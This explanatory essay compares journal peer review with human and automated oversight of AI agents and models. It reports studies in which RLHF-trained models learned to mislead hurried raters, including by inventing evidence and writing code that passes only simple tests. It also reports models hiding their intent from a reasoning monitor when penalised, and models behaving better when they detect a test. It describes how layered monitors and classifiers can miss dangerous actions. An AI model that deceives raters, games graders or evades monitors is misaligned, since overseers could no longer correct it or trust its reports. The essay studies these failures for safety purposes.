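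Nearly two weeks after the scan arrived, eleven of the bugs still needed attention, but the maintainers had read all 45 reports and caught the dangerous fix. Stenberg describes exhausted people and slower repairs, but no measurement shows that the maintainers' judgements have become less accurate. The visible losses so far are the maintainers' time and some of the secrecy that protected users.

### Approving an agent's actions

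AI agents can also ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users approve 97% of these requests in Claude Code, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests they pay more attention to larger decisions.

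Anthropic tested how carefully people check an AI agent's permission requests, using a method much like a planted-error study. It paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

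Unlike the planted-error trials in medicine, this experiment suggests that people catch less when they have more to check, although workload may not be the only cause. Testers who clicked through requests without reading them may have reached the fiftieth request more often than careful testers did. The testers also had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than people working on real projects.

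Anthropic ran the test while deciding whether to let an automated classifier approve most actions, so it had an interest in the result. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers refused only six of the 116 that it missed. Adding human approval to the classifier would therefore have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. These figures leave out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

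Many users had already stopped checking each action. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. This is the closest equivalent here to refusing to review a paper, but journal editors can see a refusal and invite someone else, whereas nobody else is asked to check when a user turns off the requests.

According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the share of sessions in which users approved everything automatically rose with experience, from about 20% among new users to over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. Some of this increase could come from selection, because people who distrust the agent are less likely to use it 750 times.

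Over the same range of experience, however, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* suggests that users may have replaced routine approvals with closer attention to moments when something looked wrong. This would be a sensible way to ration attention if dangerous actions look unusual. The interruption rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions users missed.

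In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team users. A person takes over approvals after the classifier has blocked three of the agent's actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This arrangement resembles using AI reviews to decide which papers need an expert, except that the classifier makes most decisions alone.

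### Ratings used in training

The best-known experiment on hurried raters is from 2024, when language models were much weaker. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge a model's work from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a kind of training that rewarded the model for answers people were likely to approve.

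In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct. They could see the text and the model's argument for its choice. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The training used automatic substitutes for human approval. For the questions, a second model imitated human judgements, either of similar answers or of chatbot answers in general. For the programs, the model earned a reward if its code passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

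| Task and source of the reward | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Questions, judgements of chatbot answers | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Training made the model's answers more convincing but hardly any more accurate. On the questions, the model learned to invent or select evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. On the programs, it wrote code that was harder to read and still passed the raters' tests. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't making less effort. Authors who write for hurried reviewers adapt in a similar way. But the time limits were the same before and after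 training, so the experiment doesn't measure how much hurry added to the errors.

Later work casts doubt on how well the experiment represents ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training program had cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that assigned rewards was not given the text, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct.

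Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the second setting in the table, using the full texts and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards while its accuracy fell. When they cut the texts again but kept the newer model, most of the improvement disappeared, but that pattern did not return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They didn't repeat the part with human raters or retrain the other two settings, but they would be somewhat surprised if similar flaws explained most of the effect on programs.

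In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend the missing text as realistic, because people with little time can't check a long article for every answer. Developers pay their raters, so they can avoid some of the refusals that journals face, although annotators may secretly pass the work to a language model. Developers can also give raters more time or fewer answers. The paper's critique is convincing about standard training, where a developer would normally supply the full text. But a rater with three minutes and a long article may check little more than the flawed reward model could, and training a model on that rater's approval would similarly reward persuasion.

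## Where the comparison with AI oversight fails

An AI company that wants more careful checking can hire experts, give them less to check or train software to imitate them. Few journals can do any of this. On the other hand, AI systems work much faster than human authors, and an AI agent can do damage that nobody can undo, whereas a journal can retract a flawed paper.

### Paid experts and control over output

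Developers pay the experts who judge AI output, so they don't have to rely on the experts' goodwill. A company with a mathematician under contract doesn't have to send an average of 4.5 invitations to find someone who will review a proof.

Companies can buy experts' time more easily than they can train new experts. If fifty people understand a technique and a company hires ten of them, only forty are left for everyone else. The journals' trials of paying reviewers also produced faster reviews but not better ones, and some paid annotators secretly have a language model do their work.

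Expert time has also become expensive compared with the work that experts check. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of solving ten research problems at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. If a mathematician who charges $100 an hour needed a 40-hour week to check one solution, the check would cost 20 times as much as the solution. A company can afford to check ten results this way, but not everything its models write.

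A developer can also slow its models down, whereas a journal can't stop authors from writing. In Naito's terms, the developer can lower V to keep the load V × L below the reviewers' capacity C. OpenAI has done something like this with an internal model that had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the company says it paused access to the model after noticing unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed, then wrote new evaluations and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

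A company that is able to slow down may still choose not to. In late September 2026, an advisory group of nine mathematicians published recommendations for AI companies. Сизов (2026) reports in *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* that the group's first request was for companies to stop testing hard mathematical problems on their own models. A week later, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on the group's advice but needs to keep running such tests to develop tools for scientists.

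A developer also loses much of its control over how much output a model produces once customers use it. The maintainers of curl can't decide how many security reports other people's agents write, so they are in much the same position as a journal editor. Control over output is therefore a much bigger advantage during training and internal testing than afterwards.

### Using one judgement many times

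A reviewer's report applies to one paper. A developer can use expert judgements to train an automatic grader, usually called a reward model, which then scores answers that no expert has seen. The experts compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the grader's scores to fit their choices. In the standard version, if the grader gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that an expert prefers the first is

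1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance, and a lead of two points to 88%.

Training a grader on human judgments can greatly reduce the human time needed per answer. If each of the 50,000 comparisons behind InstructGPT took five minutes, together they would take about 4,200 hours. If the resulting grader scored ten million answers, that would average 1.5 seconds of human time per answer.

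The experts' mistakes spread just as widely. If hurried experts prefer confident answers, the grader will reward confidence ten million times. The grader also becomes less reliable when a model starts to produce work unlike anything the experts compared. The developer then needs new expert judgements, and fewer people can supply them as the work becomes more advanced. Automatic graders therefore save the most expert time on familiar tasks, for which qualified people were already easiest to find.

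### Proofs that a computer can check

In May 2026, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős thought that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane could grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ greater than zero. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it (OpenAI, 2026). There were nine of them, according to Live in the Future's *An AI Just Disproved a Conjecture That 80 Years of Mathematicians Couldn't*.

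On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the company had the proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, by the next day. A proof in Lean consists of steps so small that a computer can check each one, so nobody has to read the whole argument to know it is valid.

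Part of the contrast comes from how quickly AI systems learned to write formal proofs that summer. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a May attempt by Meta to formalise 26 textbooks as "riddled with errors". In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours.

Peer review could also benefit from formal checking. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The argument grew to more than 500 pages and was not formally checked until November 2026. The start-up Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers when it formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. All the errors were minor and correctable.

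Someone still has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one mathematicians care about, because a mistake in translating it produces "a theorem that is true and off target", as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* puts it. Confirming this is much less work than checking a proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) discusses a 199-page paper about the Riemann zeta function from OpenAI's October release. The OpenAI paper's main theorem takes up nine lines in Lean and uses a standard definition of the function, so a specialist can read it in minutes.

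The formal theorem may also cover less than the paper does. OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no algorithm can solve certain logic problems in much less than exponential time. The Lean version proves a slightly slower running time than the manuscript gives, according to Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026). Either is fast enough to refute the hypothesis, but anyone who used the manuscript's exact figure would be relying on an unchecked step. In December, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a certain kind of distorted four-dimensional sphere can't exist. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean proof covers one such sphere, while the papers say there are infinitely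 many.

Many results still have no formal proof. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 problems in the October release, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Even by the higher count, about 216 problems lack one. If each needed nine mathematicians to check its proof, as the unit distance problem did, OpenAI would have to fill more than 1,900 reviewer places. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

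Formal proofs also don't show why a result is true or whether it matters. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that the Lean proof of a result in his field gives him no understanding of it, and that the paper introduces its central idea deep in the text without highlighting it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects practical uses to follow if human mathematicians understand the new ideas, unless people leave that task to AI too. When OpenAI announced the local smoothing proof, it called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). Mathematics therefore still needs experts, but computer checking has shifted some of the demand from checking proofs to understanding them.

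Most AI output isn't mathematics, so it doesn't come with a precise statement to check. A program can have a formal specification, but someone has to write it and make sure it omits nothing important. Nobody has a formal definition of a fair summary or a safe plan.

### What a random sample can find

A journal has to decide about each paper separately, but an AI developer often needs to know something more general, such as how often a model makes a certain kind of mistake. Experts can estimate this from a random sample because all of the output comes from the same model.

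Suppose that a fault affects a fraction f of outputs. The chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all free of it is (1 − f)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, this must be no more than 5%, so the number of checks needed is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f).

If the fault affects 1% of outputs, n is 299. The formula doesn't include the total number of outputs, so 299 checks are enough whether a model has written a hundred thousand answers or ten billion. The checks would take about 35 hours at seven minutes each, which is roughly how long the scientists in the *Nature* study needed to rate a criticism.

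If the fault affects one output in a million, reviewers would have to check about 3 million outputs. This would take 350,000 hours, or a year's work for almost 200 people. A fault this rare would still appear about 17 times a month in the pull requests that AI agents open on GitHub. Random sampling therefore works well for common faults but is impractical for rare ones, which include many of the most dangerous.

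The formula also assumes that the checker recognises the fault. If the checker notices it with probability d, then

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f × d).

At the *BMJ* reviewers' 29% detection rate, finding a fault that affects 1% of outputs would take 1,032 checks instead of 299. If no checker can recognise the fault, no number of checks will find it.

Developers can do better by choosing which outputs to check. OpenAI's LASER method uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick the conversations most worth evaluating. Suppose a classifier selects one output in a thousand, and the selection contains half of all occurrences of a one-in-a-million fault. The fault then affects one selected output in 2,000, and about 6,000 checks are enough instead of 3 million. However, a classifier can concentrate only the kinds of fault it can recognise, and the experts would learn nothing about the half it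 left out.

### Speed and pressure on the checker

According to OpenAI, the average result in its October release used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If checking such a result took the 12 hours that Leike allowed for reviewing a NeurIPS paper, it would take four times as long as producing it. That comparison leaves out failed attempts. The model solved only 372 of about 4,000 problems, so if every failed attempt also took three hours, each result took about 32 hours. But computers can run all of those attempts at once, while a developer can't copy the mathematicians who check the results.

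Sampling and formal proofs work well for large volumes of output because neither needs an expert to read everything. They help less when each output needs its own decision, such as whether an agent should run a particular command. A developer can make the agent wait for approval, but the agent then loses much of the speed that made it useful. The test with Claude Code users also suggested that people who approve many requests miss most of the dangerous ones.

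AI training also puts more pressure on the checker than authors put on reviewers. A researcher may receive a few sets of reviews a year and learn slowly what reviewers like. A training run can adjust a model to its grader many thousands of times, and even choosing among finished answers can exploit a weakness in the grader. If 1% of answers contain a flaw that makes the grader score them above every sound answer, a developer who generates 299 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 95% chance of keeping a flawed one. The calculation is the same as for the random sample of 299, but here generating more answers makes it more likely that a flawed one is accepted.

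Punishing the faults that a monitor finds can make them harder to detect. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using one model to read another's written reasoning for signs that it was exploiting loopholes. Penalising the monitored model for these "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehaviour, and made the model hide its intent.

The best defence is to keep some checks out of training, so that the model never learns to satisfy them. Journals can't easily do this, because authors see their reviews and tell colleagues what reviewers want. But the separation is hard to maintain, because a developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes a hidden check has made that check part of the training.

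### Copies of the same mistake

Like AI reviewers, copies of a model repeat one another's mistakes, and a checker built from the same model may make them too. Three checkers that each miss 20% of faults would together miss only 0.8% (0.2³) if their errors were independent, but still 20% if the checkers were identical.

Errors are also easier to fix when every copy of an AI model shares them. A journal that discovers a common statistical error has to persuade thousands of authors to stop making it, while a developer can correct one model and replace every copy. A mistake that all copies make often is also easy to find in a small sample of their work. Shared errors are therefore most dangerous when they are rare, or when the people checking can't recognise them.

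### Work that checkers can't follow

Authors and reviewers usually have similar training, so a reviewer with enough time could often have done similar work. This is less true of work by the best AI systems. The unit distance proof used advanced number theory to answer a question in geometry, so experts on the question didn't necessarily have expertise in the method. Correctness in such work is "hard to establish without expert review", as OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* says of its model's attempts at ten other research problems.

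The usual reply is that checking work is easier than producing it. In mathematics this is now often true even when no single person understands the whole argument. One example is Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof no human had fully understood, according to Quanta Magazine. For other work, a developer can ask a model to break its reasoning into parts that people can follow. This helps if the parts are separate, but an expert could approve every step of a long plan and still miss a danger that arises only when the steps are combined.

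Experts can also disagree about work they do understand. In a comment quoted by OpenAI, the mathematician Thomas Bloom asked whether the unit distance proof had taught people anything new about the problem, and answered with a "moderated yes". Daniel Litt, who had helped to verify the proof, called it "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. These are judgements of significance, which the ICLR chairs don't want researchers to hand over to AI.

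### Errors without retraction or replication

A false paper can do harm before its journal retracts it, for example if doctors follow it, but the retraction warns later readers. There may be no equivalent to retraction when an AI agent deletes the only copy of a database or sends confidential files to a stranger. Checking such actions afterwards can explain the damage but can't prevent it.

Engineers can make many of an AI agent's actions reversible by having it work on a copy of a program, keeping backups, or delaying large payments. People can then concentrate on the few actions that nobody can undo. Peer review lacks this option because a journal can't publish a paper provisionally and later make readers forget it. However, someone has to know in advance which actions are irreversible, and an agent with broad access can take steps that its designers never listed.

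Scientists can also catch errors after publication. Researchers who build on a false result may find that it doesn't work, and rivals gain prestige by refuting it. Few people have a similar reason to check an answer that a chatbot gave one user in private. Outsiders also can't repeat an experiment on a model that its developer hasn't released. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results in its October release.

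Some AI output gets this kind of scrutiny. Anyone can rerun OpenAI's published Lean files, and an outside group has already done so for the zeta function result. For the models themselves, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. This is a useful substitute for rivals, but four organisations working with a developer's permission are a much smaller check than a research field that is free to disagree.

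### AI systems that oversee AI

AI systems can do most of the routine checking. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several automatic layers that examine the activity of the company's own models, starting with quick probes of a model's internal state and ending with automated investigations. People respond to the findings.

Suppose agents complete a million tasks a day. The first layer passes on 1% of them as suspicious, and each of the next two layers passes on a tenth of what it receives, which leaves 100 tasks for people to examine. At half an hour each, that takes 50 hours a day, compared with 500,000 hours if people examined every task.

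The drawback is that a person sees a dangerous task only if every layer flags it. If three layers each independently catch 90% of the dangerous tasks that reach them, about 27% of dangerous tasks never reach a person (1 − 0.9³). Developers can make the early layers more sensitive, but then more harmless tasks reach the later ones.

To measure the 90% detection rate to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 385 tasks known to be dangerous. OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. This is a planted-error study with a machine as the reviewer, and as in studies of human reviewers, the planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. People have to decide which past incidents count and whether the simulated attacks are realistic.

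Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than usual, which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) calls "eval-awareness". A developer can use a second AI system to judge whether a test was realistic, and a third to check the second. But all three may agree only because they share a mistake, so the developer eventually needs evidence that doesn't depend on another model's judgment. An expert can provide it by examining some of the cases or confirming that a formal statement means what it should. Some failures, such as a program crash, can be recognized without an expert, but many serious faults are harder to spot.

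AI systems can also help find faults that nobody has thought to test for. In one method from OpenAI, models search real conversations for signs in users' reactions that an answer didn't help, even if the users didn't realise it. This should work best for mistakes that confuse or irritate users, because a user who believes a convincing falsehood may give no sign that anything is wrong.

With automatic checkers, the amount of expert work depends more on how many kinds of fault matter and how often the models change than on how many outputs there are. If experts needed 385 test cases for each of 20 kinds of fault, and spent half an hour on each case, testing the checkers for one new model would take 3,850 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. A large company could easily pay for that if it could find people able to judge the cases. However, the testing would not reveal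 kinds of fault outside those 20.
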